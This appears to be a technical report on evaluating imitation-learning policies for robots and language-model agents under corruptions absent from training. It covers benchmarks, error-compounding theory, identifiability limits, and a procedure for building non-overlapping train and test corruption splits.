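# Testing imitation policies on corruptions they were not trained on

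## Imitation policies, corruptions and what "held out" means

An imitation policy is a rule that maps observations to actions, learned from recordings of an expert. Engineers use such policies to control robots and to run software agents built on language models. The policies copy the expert well under the conditions of the recordings, but they often fail when a lens gets dirty, a motor command arrives late or someone words the instruction differently. Researchers therefore disturb them on purpose before anyone relies on them. They usually train a policy on some disturbances, test it on others, and treat success on the new ones as evidence of robustness. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the test disturbances differ from the training ones, and researchers use the phrase "unseen corruption" for both small and large differences.

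### Copying an expert

Suppose a person steers a robot arm by remote control to pick up a cup, a couple of hundred times, while cameras film the table and sensors log the joint angles. Each moment of each recording pairs the camera images and sensor readings with the command the person gave next. Behaviour cloning trains a policy on these pairs by ordinary supervised learning. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) defines training as a search for the policy π that minimises (1/N) Σ −log π(a | s) over N recorded pairs of situation s and expert action a. This makes the expert's actions as probable as possible given the recorded situations.

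That formula has no term for the cup. If a red block stood at the edge of the picture in every recording, a policy that depends on the block can score as well as one that depends on the cup. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) describes a very similar case, in which the learned policy failed when a red polymer block disappeared from the background, and also when the routing of a cable along the arm changed.

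Behavioral cloning is a simple method, but modern large-scale robot control relies mainly on it, according to Park and Levine (2026) in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*. Many of the large policies are vision-language-action models, pretrained networks that take images and an instruction and output robot actions. They commonly output a "chunk", a short sequence of future actions, and the robot executes some or all of it before the next prediction.

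Most language-model agents are also imitation policies, because they learn by supervised fine-tuning on expert trajectories. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) equates this training with behaviour cloning and says it leaves agents brittle in novel states. The expert is often a stronger model. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), a demonstration alternates between environment outputs and agent steps, and each agent step contains reasoning text and actions such as tool calls. A garbled search result affects such an agent roughly as a blurred image affects the arm.

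### Bad recordings and bad conditions

"Corruption" can also mean bad training data. A tenth of the cup recordings might be bad, for example, because the operator fumbled or the log lost some commands. Liu and colleagues define the extreme version, in which an adversary picks any fixed fraction below one half of the recorded pairs and overwrites them with arbitrary values, and the learner must still recover the expert's policy. On a simulated hopping robot, the performance of ordinary behaviour cloning collapsed as the bad fraction rose to 20%, while that of their variant, which uses the median loss over batches of data instead of the mean, barely changed.

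*Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) corrupted training data in several ways at once. Success rates on LIBERO, a common set of simulated manipulation tasks, fell by 12.9 percentage points with standard fine-tuning and by 6.8 with the paper's reweighting method. For language agents, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) describes filtering malformed tool calls and repeated text out of expert trajectories before training.

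From here on, this report covers test-time corruption, which occurs when the policy runs, even though the training recordings may be good. There is no particular reason to expect methods for handling bad recordings to help. For example, taking a median over batches protects training from wrong labels, but it doesn't protect the policy if the camera fogs up after training.

A perturbation is any deliberate change to the conditions of a test. It counts as a corruption if it degrades or alters what the policy receives or sends while the task stays the same. For visual changes, *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) gives the workable criterion that the image changes while the underlying task state stays the same and the demonstrated action remains valid. A different table surface meets this criterion, but shutting the cup in a cupboard does not, because the arm must now open a door first. *LIBERO-VPro*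 (2026), a benchmark of visual disturbances, mixes true corruptions with changes that fail the criterion, and a policy that fails on the latter has failed at a changed task rather than a corrupted version of the original.

In *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) criticised the usual practice of testing imitation learning in the same environment used to produce the demonstrations. They found that standard methods for reducing overfitting gave policies narrow perceptual invariances but did not help them generalise to settings that required substantially different behaviour.

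Corruption can enter through the sensors, the actions, the dynamics or the instructions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, sort 22 perturbations by their point of entry and publish the settings for three severities. Applied to the cup, some of them look like this:

| Point of entry | What happens to the cup arm | Mildest and strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors (camera) | Motion blur | Blur kernel of 5 pixels; 15 pixels |
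| Sensors (camera) | Something covers part of the view | 10% of the image; 40% |
| Sensors (body) | The reading of the hand's position is noisy | Standard deviation of 1 cm; 5 cm |
| Actions | Commands arrive late | 1 control step; 5 steps |
| Dynamics | The cup's mass and friction differ | Factor of 0.8 to 1.25; 0.5 to 2 |
| Instructions | Typing errors | 3% of characters; 24% |

The dynamics row uses the term "corruption" slightly loosely, since images and commands stay intact and only the effect of a command changes. Severity levels are defined separately for each family, which is the set of corruptions that one procedure makes with different parameters. The strongest blur and the strongest delay have the same severity label, but this doesn't make their severities comparable.

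### Recorded frames and closed loops

The easy way to test the cup policy is to set some recordings aside, run the policy on their frames, and measure how far its predicted actions are from the expert's. A tester can blur the frames first. The arm never moves in this recorded-data test. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions determine what it observes next. If the hand drifts two centimetres to the left, the next image is taken from there, perhaps from a position that the demonstrator rarely visited. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes that another error is more likely in such positions.

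A policy can score well on held-out demonstrations and still fail on the robot. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) trained four kinds of policy for a real pick-and-place arm on 12 to 200 demonstrations, scored 82 checkpoints on 25 held-out demonstrations, and compared the scores with 930 runs on the robot. The policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs, and in 96% of its runs the arm never left its resting position. Demonstrations cannot contain that failure, because the demonstrator always went on to move. They also began with idle moments in which holding still was the correct answer, so a policy that never moved scored well on those frames. Cutting the idle moments out of the training data raised success from 2 runs in 40 to 34 in 70.

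Some of the reversal between policies is an artefact of their different prediction windows, which ranged from 24 to 100 steps, because errors grow with distance into the future. But two policies with the same 50-step window had nearly equal errors on recordings (4.98 and 5.11), while their success rates on the robot were 38% and 73%. For the weaker of the two, lower error on recordings was still closely associated with greater success among the runs in which the arm started (rank correlation −0.81). All of these results come from one task on one arm in one laboratory.

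Park and Levine found a related mismatch in simulation, where they could control the data. On two tasks, the loss on unseen recordings kept rising during training, yet closed-loop performance generally did not fall. Stopping at the lowest loss would have given a substantially worse policy. Cowling offers a partial explanation for policies that generate actions by removing noise from a random starting point. Their loss measures how well the network repairs a noisy action at every level of noise, not the quality of the final action.

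The gap matters even more for corruption tests. A recorded-data test has no natural way to include a command that arrives five steps late, because the delay cannot change what was already recorded. Cowling's robot also faced an unplanned corruption, because the room was dimmer during the runs than during the recordings. The policy that rarely started did start in 2 of 50 runs in dim light and 16 of 50 in brighter light. Recordings made under the training lights could not have revealed this difference.

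### Success retained

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as maintaining task performance under disturbances and changes. The simplest measure of robustness is success retained, the success rate under corruption divided by the success rate on clean episodes. If a robot arm picks up a cup in 90% of clean episodes and 63% of blurred ones, it retains 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70 of its success. Chen and colleagues call the same ratio relative robustness. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) gives the performance drop rate, which is one minus this ratio, or 30% in this example.

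Success retained is a ratio, so it doesn't show the success rates behind it. In the results of Chen and colleagues, AVA-VLA fell from 95.00% to 49.67% and OpenVLA-OFT from 92.50% to 48.64%. AVA-VLA completed more of the disturbed episodes, but its success retained is slightly lower (0.523 against 0.526) because its clean success rate was higher. The ratio is also subject to sampling error. With 100 clean and 100 blurred episodes, the cup arm's 0.70 is compatible with anything from about 0.6 to 0.8.

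The choice of corruptions also affects the ratio. *RobustVLA* (2025) tested 17 perturbations and found that actions were the most fragile of four channels. In LIBERO-MOR, seven models retained an average of 61% of their performance under action perturbations, compared with 54 to 56% under perturbations of vision, language or body sensing. The two sets of tests used different perturbations and different models, so which channel appears most fragile depends partly on the test.

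A policy can also get a high ratio without being robust to the corruption. *LIBERO-VPro* masks the object that the robot must pick up, at several strengths, and the model π0.5 still succeeds in 93.4% of episodes, against 97.2% normally. The model is probably relying on where the object usually stands, so the result is less impressive than it would be if the object could stand anywhere. The benchmark therefore labels such conditions diagnostic and does not count high scores on them as robustness. When the masks cover the gripper and the points of contact, success drops to 47.5%.

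Success rates don't measure how the robot completed the task. An arm that bangs a cup down may earn the same score as one that places it gently. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) compared successful runs of three models under seven perturbation conditions and found cases where success rates were similar but the robot's behaviour differed substantially.

### Degrees of "unseen"

Something is held out if it was used neither to train the model nor to choose the model or its settings. The second condition is easy to break. If a developer compares ten checkpoints on foggy images and keeps the best, fog is no longer held out, even though the model never trained on it.

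In ordinary machine learning the held-out items are new examples of the same kind, like Cowling's 25 demonstrations. With corruptions, the novelty can sit at several levels:

| New at test time | Cup arm trained on | Cup arm tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter value | 9-pixel motion blur, horizontal or vertical | 9-pixel motion blur, diagonal |
| Severity | Motion blur of 5 and 9 pixels | Motion blur of 15 pixels |
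| Family | Motion blur | Defocus blur |
| Physical mechanism | Several kinds of blur | Commands that arrive late |
| Combination | Blur alone, late commands alone | Both in one episode |
| Timing | Blur from the first frame | Blur that sets in as the gripper closes |

The first four rows run roughly from near to far, while a new combination or a new timing can occur at any distance. Distance does not determine difficulty. In LIBERO-MOR, OpenVLA-OFT retained 60.5% of its success under mild motion blur and 2.2% under strong motion blur, while TBD-VLA stayed near 68% throughout. For some policies, an increase in severity may well be harder than a change of family. The border between family and mechanism is also a matter of judgement. Dead pixels and a hanging vine both remove part of a depth image, and they could be counted as one mechanism or two.

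Published usage covers most of the table. In *REDACT*, Kirdwichai, Driskell-Poole and colleagues (2026) use "unseen" for corruption families absent from training. They trained a legged robot's policy on clean depth images, partly by imitation of a teacher policy, then tested it with random false depths, Gaussian noise, patches of missing pixels and an obstructing vine. They also used only clean runs to set the policy's thresholds for discarding suspicious image regions, which satisfies the second half of the definition.

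In *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026), "unknown" means that the policy receives no information about the type of disturbance or when it begins. Episodes start with clean images, and the corruption appears partway through the task. The policy is then in the middle of a plan it formed before the change, so it can pass or fail for reasons that a test with blur from the first frame would not reveal.

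The meaning of "held out" is less clear in *STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which describes its unseen perturbations as families held out from robustness training. The unseen visual score for its OpenVLA model, 68.63%, equals the average over four "dynamic artifacts": Gaussian, uniform, speckle and salt-and-pepper noise. Noises with the same four names also appear among the seen perturbations, under "photometric degradation". The unseen versions apparently differ in how the noise varies over time, which would make this a test of new timing, or perhaps of new parameter values, more than of a new family. *STRONG-VLA* also tests garbled text together with a partly covered image. Both are on the seen list, but training hardened the model against text and image disturbances in separate stages, so the combination is new.

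*Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) reports simulated comparisons in which every method trained on equal shares of clean depth, mild noise and saturated noise. This is a fair way to compare methods under a known corruption, but it holds out no severity level or corruption family.

With ready-made models, it is harder to tell which corruptions were held out. Chen and colleagues introduced their perturbations only at evaluation, but they tested released or adapted checkpoints, whose original training may have included unnoticed blurring or colour changes. To place a result in the table, a reader needs the corruption schedule for both the training and test episodes. The schedule sets the family, severity, channel, start time and duration of the corruption in each episode.

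## What theory says about a policy facing a corruption it never saw

Mathematical results describe how much damage a small error can do over a long episode. Other results show that training data alone cannot guarantee correct behaviour under a new corruption. A guarantee also needs an assumption about how the new corruption relates to those seen in training, and most such assumptions are hard to check.

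### How small errors grow

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come independently from the same source, but this assumption fails in a closed loop. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting bound on lost performance grows with the square of the episode's length.

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert visits. The policy's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The probability that the policy departs from the expert at least once is at most Tε. After a departure, the policy may reach situations the expert never visited and incur a cost of 1 on every remaining step, which adds at most T to the total. Multiplying this by the probability of a departure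 gives T²ε.

The bound is tight, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out. They cite a sequence-prediction problem with an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes. The formula fits a two-valued signal in which one error reverses every later output until another error reverses it back. For an episode of 200 steps, the numbers are:

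| Error per step | Chance of no error, if errors are independent | Average number of errors, if each affects one step | Average number of wrong outputs, if errors reverse what follows | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 82% | 0.2 | 18 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 13% | 2 | 76 | 400 |

The last entry exceeds 200, the highest possible cost, so the bound is empty at that error rate.

Suppose motion blur raises the cup arm's error rate from 0.001 to 0.01, and any error spoils the grasp. Success falls from 82% to 13%, and success retained is 0.16, even though the policy acts correctly on 99% of steps. Over 20 steps, the same error rates would give a success retained of 0.83. So a policy can look much more fragile on a long task than on a short one. Real errors are probably not independent, since one confusing image is usually followed by another. This clustering leaves more episodes error-free than these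 figures imply.

The T²ε bound also applies under a sensor corruption if one treats the corruption and the policy as a single rule from true states to actions. But ε must then be the error rate under that corruption, and a low error rate on clean recordings doesn't guarantee that ε is low.

### Teaching recovery

Ross and Bagnell's bound is pessimistic because the policy has no examples to follow once it strays from the demonstrations. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, call this the fundamental limitation of behaviour cloning. In their manipulation tasks, cloned policies trained on five to ten times as many demonstrations still performed worse than a method that plans how to recover from mistakes.

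Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's recordings. It then runs its own policy, and the expert labels each state that the policy reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner adds these labels to the data, retrains and repeats. The extra cost of the best resulting policy is at most uTε plus a constant, which is linear in T when u does not grow with T. Here ε is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected. The result needs several assumptions:

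- The expert can label any state that the policy reaches.
- One wrong action costs at most u extra if the expert takes over afterwards.
- The training loss is bounded, strongly convex and at least as large as the error rate. Neural networks generally fail the convexity condition with respect to their weights.
- The number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT, and each round supplies unlimited episodes. Versions for finite data need more rounds.

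Whether the second assumption holds depends on the task. If the arm nudges the cup, the expert can correct the grasp within a few steps, so u is small. If the arm knocks the cup off the table, the rest of the episode is lost, so u is of order T and the bound is quadratic again.

DAgger's labels also come from states the policy reached under training conditions. In fog, the policy would make different mistakes and reach different states, where ε may be much larger. An engineer could collect labels in fog, but fog would then be a training corruption.

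*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds noise to the expert's commands during the demonstration, which forces the expert to show how to recover. This avoids the tedium of labelling a robot's bad moves and the risk of letting a half-trained policy drive. After each batch, the method compares the policy's actions with the expert's and adjusts the noise to resemble the policy's errors. With four people teaching a Toyota robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART improved performance by 62% on average over behaviour cloning.

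The theory behind DART is weaker than this result might suggest. Laskey and colleagues bound the gap between the policy's loss on the noisy demonstrations and its loss when it acts by T√(D/2), where T is the number of steps in an episode and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two distributions of episodes differ. With a loss between 0 and 1 per step, the gap cannot exceed T, so the bound is uninformative once D reaches 2. They prove that noise lowers this upper bound whenever the policy makes errors, but not that it lowers the gap itself. The proof also assumes that the noise doesn't change how the expert behaves, and human demonstrators may well behave differently when the controls shake.

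Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, show that noise of a fixed size, equal in all directions, is enough if the expert's control is stable. Stable here means that after k steps, the effect of a disturbance is at most Cρᵏ times its original size, where C is a constant and ρ is below 1. If the policy's action differs from the expert's by at most δ in every state it visits, its path stays within Cδ/(1 − ρ) of the expert's. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, errors of up to 1 mm in every command displace the arm by at most 10 mm.

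This inequality holds whatever caused the wrong commands, including a corruption that was absent from training. So recovery training can help with an unseen camera fault that changes the commands only slightly. It helps much less if the fault sends the arm to the wrong cup, because δ is then large. A developer can't know δ for a new fault without testing the policy on it.

### Newer results on long episodes

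The quadratic bound describes a worst case, and a better analysis can improve on it. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied cloning with the −log π loss from the previous section. For a deterministic expert, they bound the lost reward by a multiple of R·log|Π|/n, where R is the range of the total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recordings. This bound depends on episode length only if R does. It assumes that the expert is one of the candidates and that the policy uses the same parameters at every step. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the gap in reward between the cloned policy and the expert did not grow with episode length.

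That analysis requires the learner to match the expert's actions exactly most of the time. This is plausible for an agent that chooses among words or tool calls, but a robot arm that outputs real numbers will nearly always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that if the imitator is smooth, deterministic and reacts only to the current state, its errors can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even in systems that damp disturbances by themselves.

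Executing actions in chunks, which is already common practice, partly avoids the problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently long chunks keep errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable without feedback from the policy, as an arm can be when a low-level controller tracks the commanded positions. In unstable systems, plain expert recordings are not enough for any learning method in the worst case, so the demonstrations themselves must change. Chunking also has a drawback for corruption tests, because the arm executes each chunk without using new observations and cannot respond to a disturbance until the chunk ends.

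Recordings are also less useful when the expert makes mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert who takes a random wrong action at some rate. Once that rate exceeds about one mistake per episode, the number of recordings a learner needs to match the error-free expert may grow exponentially with episode length. If the learner can ask the same noisy expert what to do in the states the learner itself reaches, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially.

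All of these results assume that the policy is trained and used in the same environment. They describe how errors spread, but they do not predict how many errors a new corruption will cause.

### Corruptions that hide the right action

Suppose a policy is told to pick up a red cup that stands beside a blue one, and a camera fault turns the image grey. If the cups have the same shape and brightness, the image is the same whether the red cup is on the left or the right. A memoryless policy chooses from the current observation alone, so it must reach left with the same probability p in both cases. It succeeds with probability p when the red cup is on the left and 1 − p when it is on the right. If both arrangements are equally common, average success is 50% for every value of p.

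A policy with 95% success on clean images would therefore retain at most 0.53 of its success. No memoryless policy could do better, even though this ratio makes the policy look fragile. A ceiling policy, trained on the test corruption itself, helps detect such cases. If its success rate also stays near 50%, the corruption has probably removed the necessary information, although poor training could produce the same result.

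Most corruptions remove only some of the information. Suppose the gripper should close at one position and keep moving at another 2 cm away, both positions are equally likely, and the policy has only a noisy position reading. If the noise is Gaussian, the best rule is a threshold halfway between the two positions. With a standard deviation of 1 cm, the mildest setting of Chen and colleagues, this rule is right 84% of the time. At their strongest setting, 5 cm, it is right 58% of the time, so no policy could make 90% of these decisions correctly from single readings.

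Memory can raise the limit. Averaging 25 independent readings while the hand rests reduces the noise from 5 cm to 1 cm and brings accuracy back to 84%. A policy that saw the cups before the picture turned grey could remember which one was red. The corruption's start time therefore affects how much success is possible, as well as how hard the episode is.

Different states can also look alike before anyone adds a corruption. Sriraman and colleagues note that a human demonstrator often has more sensory input than the robot. If the operator looked straight at a cup that the robot's camera could not see, the recordings contain different correct actions for the same image. The policy's clean success rate then already includes some of the loss caused by states that look alike.

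### Two worlds with the same training data

A policy can fail on a corruption that preserves all the information in an image if it never learned how to interpret that corruption. Suppose the training recordings contain clean, blurred and dim images, and the test images have a purple fringe around the edge. In world A, the fringe comes from a cheap lens that leaves the picture otherwise normal, while in world B it comes from a lens assembly that also mirrors the picture. If a test image shows the cup on the left, the arm should go left in world A and right in world B.

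The training data are identical in the two worlds, so a learning method produces the same policy in both. If that policy goes left with probability p, it succeeds with probability p in world A and 1 − p in world B, so in at least one world it succeeds no more than half the time. More demonstrations of the same kind, more blur or a larger network won't help, because none of them distinguishes the worlds. A ceiling policy fails in the grey-cup example, but here it would do well in either world, because fringed training images with the expert's actions would show whether the picture is mirrored.

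Simchowitz and colleagues prove their result with a two-worlds argument that involves no corruption. The learner faces one of two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system steady but would destabilise the other, and the learner has too few recordings to tell which system it faces. Both systems settle by themselves, so doing nothing would be safe, but it would not imitate either expert. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well enough destabilises one of the systems, and small errors then grow exponentially. A learner that knew the dynamics could avoid this.

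World B is contrived, and an engineer would reasonably bet on world A. The argument shows only that when a policy succeeds under a new corruption, something other than the training data has favoured the right world, such as the design of the network or a chance resemblance between the old corruptions and the new one. It doesn't show that policies usually fail. Pretraining on a wide range of images may help because the images contain evidence about how cameras usually fail, but that evidence then counts as training data.

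### Assuming that the new corruption is close

A guarantee becomes possible if an assumption rules out one of the worlds, for example by limiting the distance between the new corruption and those in training. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) developed this idea for image classifiers in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. For an image x, let S(x) be the set of altered versions that training covers, and let T(x) be a larger set that an attacker may use later. They ask how much worse the classifier's worst-case loss can be over T than over S.

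The bound on the extra loss depends on the network's internal features, the numbers it computes before the final classification. The "variation" V(T) is the largest difference in features between any two versions of an image altered by the new attack T, averaged over all images. The extra loss is at most ρσV(T), where ρ and σ limit how steeply the loss and the final classifier can change. The extra loss is therefore small if the new attack barely changes the features.

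A developer can measure V(S), the variation under the known corruptions, but not V(T), the variation under the new ones. Dai and colleagues relate the two with an "expansion function" s, which must satisfy V(T) ≤ s(V(S)) for every feature extractor in the model class and must go to zero as V(S) does. Low variation under the known corruptions then implies low variation under the new ones.

If training used only clean images, no expansion function exists in general. S(x) then contains only x, so the variation V(S) is zero for every network, even if its features change greatly under the new attack. An expansion function does exist for linear features and standard limits on pixel changes, provided the features don't stretch some directions far more than others. In the simplest case, doubling the permitted change doubles the variation.

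For neural networks, the existence of an expansion function is unproven, and the authors warn that their bounds can be loose and may predict losses poorly. They measured 315 checkpoints of one architecture and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the variation in each of four pairs of known and new attacks. Because they needed the new attack to draw the line, a developer can usefully repeat this check for any corruption on a list, but not for one that nobody has thought of.

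Training for low variation helped somewhat. One small-image classifier's accuracy against the combined attacks rose from 2.48% to 12.59%, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 82.83% to 72.91%.

The guarantee for classifiers covers one decision, but a policy makes hundreds. The T²ε bound guarantees an extra cost below 1 over a 200-step episode only if the error rate is below 1 in 40,000, and a loose bound on a single decision is unlikely to establish a rate that low. Pixel distance is also a poor measure for many corruptions, and it doesn't apply to a command that arrives five steps late.

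### Assuming a shared invariance

A corruption can be very large and still harmless if it changes only things that the policy ignores. In *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023) assume that each observation x combines a state s, which determines the expert's action, with noise η, which does not. They also assume that the state follows the same dynamics in every environment, while the noise may behave differently in each. For the cup arm, s would include the position of the cup and η the colour of the wall. A policy that uses only s acts the same way however η changes, so no limit on distance is necessary.

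The method needs recordings from at least two environments that differ in η. It trains an encoder to extract s so that a classifier cannot identify from s which environment a recording came from. It also requires s and η to predict the next observation together while sharing as little information as possible. A further penalty discourages actions that lead away from the expert's usual observations.

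Three simulated control tasks included false clues, made by copying some state variables and multiplying them by 1 in one training environment and 2 in the other. In the tests, the multiplier lay between −1 and 1. For an Atari game, the training pictures were rotated 10 degrees to the left or right, and the test pictures were upright. The method consistently outperformed the alternatives. On hospital records with an added misleading variable, it predicted decisions about mechanical ventilation with 85.5% accuracy, against 78.3% for behaviour cloning, though this comparison used only recorded data.

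These results show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, and the experimenters largely ensured that by adding the disturbances themselves. On a real robot, the assumptions are harder to establish:

- The state must be recoverable from the observation. Heavy blur or an obstruction can violate this, and the grey cups certainly do. A ceiling policy gives a partial check for any corruption that the tester can reproduce.
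- The recordings must include everything that influenced the expert. An operator who listens to the motor, or sees the table from another angle, breaks this condition, and the recordings may not show it.
- The training environments must differ in the irrelevant features. A tester can verify that they differ, but not that they differ in every respect that will matter later.

Even if all three assumptions hold, the purple fringe remains a problem. In world B, the cup's position can still be recovered from the mirrored picture, the expert still acts on that position alone, and the training environments still differ in blur and brightness. The assumptions therefore ensure that a good policy exists, but not that the training data are enough to identify it. Bica and colleagues leave bounds on the error in new environments to future work. An encoder that extracts s correctly under the new corruption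 would give a guarantee, but a tester can confirm that it does so only for corruptions they already have, for example by showing the policy clean and corrupted images of the same scene and comparing its actions.

### Assuming one source of corruptions

The remaining option is to assume that training, test and future corruptions are all drawn at random from the same fixed distribution. World B may still exist under this assumption, but it is either common enough to appear in a large sample or rare enough to have little effect on average success. Success on held-out draws then estimates average success on future draws, with an uncertainty that depends on the number of corruption families drawn, not just the number of episodes. A policy with high average success can still fail completely on a rare corruption.

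A related condition allows the odds to change. Dai and colleagues cite earlier work that found learning feasible when the test distribution lies in the convex hull of the training distributions, meaning it is a mixture of them. If a policy succeeds in 80% of blurred episodes and 60% of noisy ones, it will succeed in between 60% and 80% of any mixture of the two. Episodes with a blur of 7 pixels are not a mixture of episodes with blurs of 5 and 9 pixels, although they lie between them in severity. The upright pictures in the Atari test were not a mixture of the rotated ones either.

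A tester can make the lottery assumption true within a benchmark by randomly assigning corruption families to training or testing. On a factory floor, the odds of each corruption shift as lenses age, seasons change and someone replaces a motor. Maintenance records can reveal past shifts, but they can't show that next year's faults will have the same odds.

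## How to build training and test corruptions that do not overlap

Randomly assigning corruption families to training and testing gives each family the same chance of landing in the test, but it doesn't keep similar families together. Suppose an engineer wants to test the cup arm with eight families that form four similar pairs:

| Group | Families |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise; shot noise, which resembles the grain of a dim photograph |
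| Blur | Motion blur; defocus blur |
| Covered view | A patch over part of the image; a dark border |
| Command timing | Late commands; skipped commands |

The eight families can be split into four for training and four for testing in 70 ways. Only 6 of these splits keep every pair together, because there are only 6 ways to choose two of the four pairs for training. Of the other 64 splits (91%), 48 separate two pairs and 16 separate all four. Across all 70 splits, an average of 2.3 of the four test families have a near twin in training.

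Near twins can raise the score a lot when one is in the training set and the other is in the test set. Suppose a policy retains 0.9 of its success on a test family if it trained on that family's twin, and 0.5 otherwise. Its average over the test families is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 depending on the split, with a mean of 0.73 over all 70 splits. The engineer who wants to know how the arm performs under a new kind of corruption needs the 0.5 figure, which only 6 of the splits give.

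Assigning each group of similar corruption families entirely to training or entirely to test keeps similar corruptions from appearing in both. With eight families in four similar pairs, this leaves four independent draws. The estimate is rougher than it would be with eight, but the eight families were never independent because the two in each pair are similar.

### The split, step by step

1. Write down the claim before training. For the cup arm, it might be that the policy retains at least 70% of its clean success under kinds of corruption absent from training.
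2. List the families that the claim covers, and record the operations that produce each one.
3. Group the families by mechanism. If it is unclear whether two families are similar, put them in the same group.
4. Randomly assign whole groups to training, selection or the final test. With four groups, there are 12 ways to use two for training, one for selection and one for the test. Suppose the draw gives noise and blur to training, command timing to selection and covered views to the test.
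5. Fix the severity and timing of every corruption.
6. Fix the random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, and save the full corruption schedule.
7. Train the policy, choose its settings on the selection group, and then run the final test once. The test compares clean episodes, seen corruptions, held-out corruptions and a ceiling policy.

The claim in step 1 needs supporting detail. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) recommends fixing the operating conditions, the model version, the training exposure, the number of trials, the permitted retries and the rules for ending an episode. Setting pass marks in advance also helps. *GenPHRI* (2026), a pipeline for training robots to bathe and scratch people, sets minimum success rates for the simulated bodies used in training and for held-out bodies. It also flags a policy if its success rate is more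 than 25 percentage points lower on the held-out bodies. A tester could set a similar limit for corruptions.

A policy may do worse on held-out corruptions only because they are more severe than the training ones. To avoid this, the engineer can run a policy trained only on clean recordings and adjust the severities until its success rate falls by about the same proportion in every group of corruptions. Start times should follow the same distribution in training and testing, unless the claim is about corruptions that begin partway through an episode.

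Fixed seeds allow a paired comparison. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), each policy runs on the same object layouts with the same policy seeds in every scene condition. Suppose the cup arm succeeds in 90 of 100 clean episodes and 63 of 100 corrupted ones. The standard error of the 27-point drop is 5.7 points if the clean and corrupted layouts are unrelated. It falls to 4.4 points if the layouts are the same and the arm fails the corrupted version of every layout it failed clean. This modest gain takes no extra work in simulation.

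The recordings also need to be split. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) divides 442 recordings by whole episode, 398 for training and 44 held out, because neighbouring frames from one episode would otherwise end up in both sets. It also evaluates every policy at a checkpoint fixed in advance, after 8,000 training steps, so no data is needed to select one.

A program can check a saved schedule for exact duplicates. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025) describes a similar check for Labyrinth, a maze benchmark. The software hashes each maze's structure into a short identifying code and rejects any maze already in the training, evaluation or test set. But the paper notes that small mazes with different walls may still share the same route to the goal. Two corruptions can likewise have different schedule entries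 and nearly the same effect on the arm, so the engineer also needs a measure of similarity.

### Distance between corruptions

Much of the evidence about similarity comes from image classifiers trained with data augmentation, which means randomly altering the training images. Researchers usually exclude any alteration that has the same name as a test corruption. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that the remaining alterations can still resemble the test corruptions. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested them on motion blur, which none of the training schemes contained. Classifiers trained on shifted or warped images did clearly better than one trained without any of these schemes, while those trained on images with changed colours did no better. The training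 code overlaid several altered copies of each image, and overlaid shifted copies look like motion blur.

To measure this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues represented every transform as a point in a feature space. They took a classifier trained without any special augmentation and read the numbers f̂(x) that its last hidden layer computes for an image x. The position of a transform t is the average change it causes in those numbers:

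f(t) = average over images x of [f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)]

Two transforms are similar if their points are close, even if they change individual pixels differently.

An augmentation scheme produces many transforms, so its distance from a corruption could be defined in several ways. The distance between the two averages turned out to be a poor predictor of error. When the training images contained a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (random bright and dark pixels), error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the images had that noise. A few similar examples were enough. Mintun and colleagues therefore defined the Minimal Sample Distance, which depends only on the closest augmentation:

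MSD = minimum over sampled augmentations a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖

Here c stands for samples of the corruption. They used 100 images, 100 samples of each corruption and 100,000 sampled augmentations.

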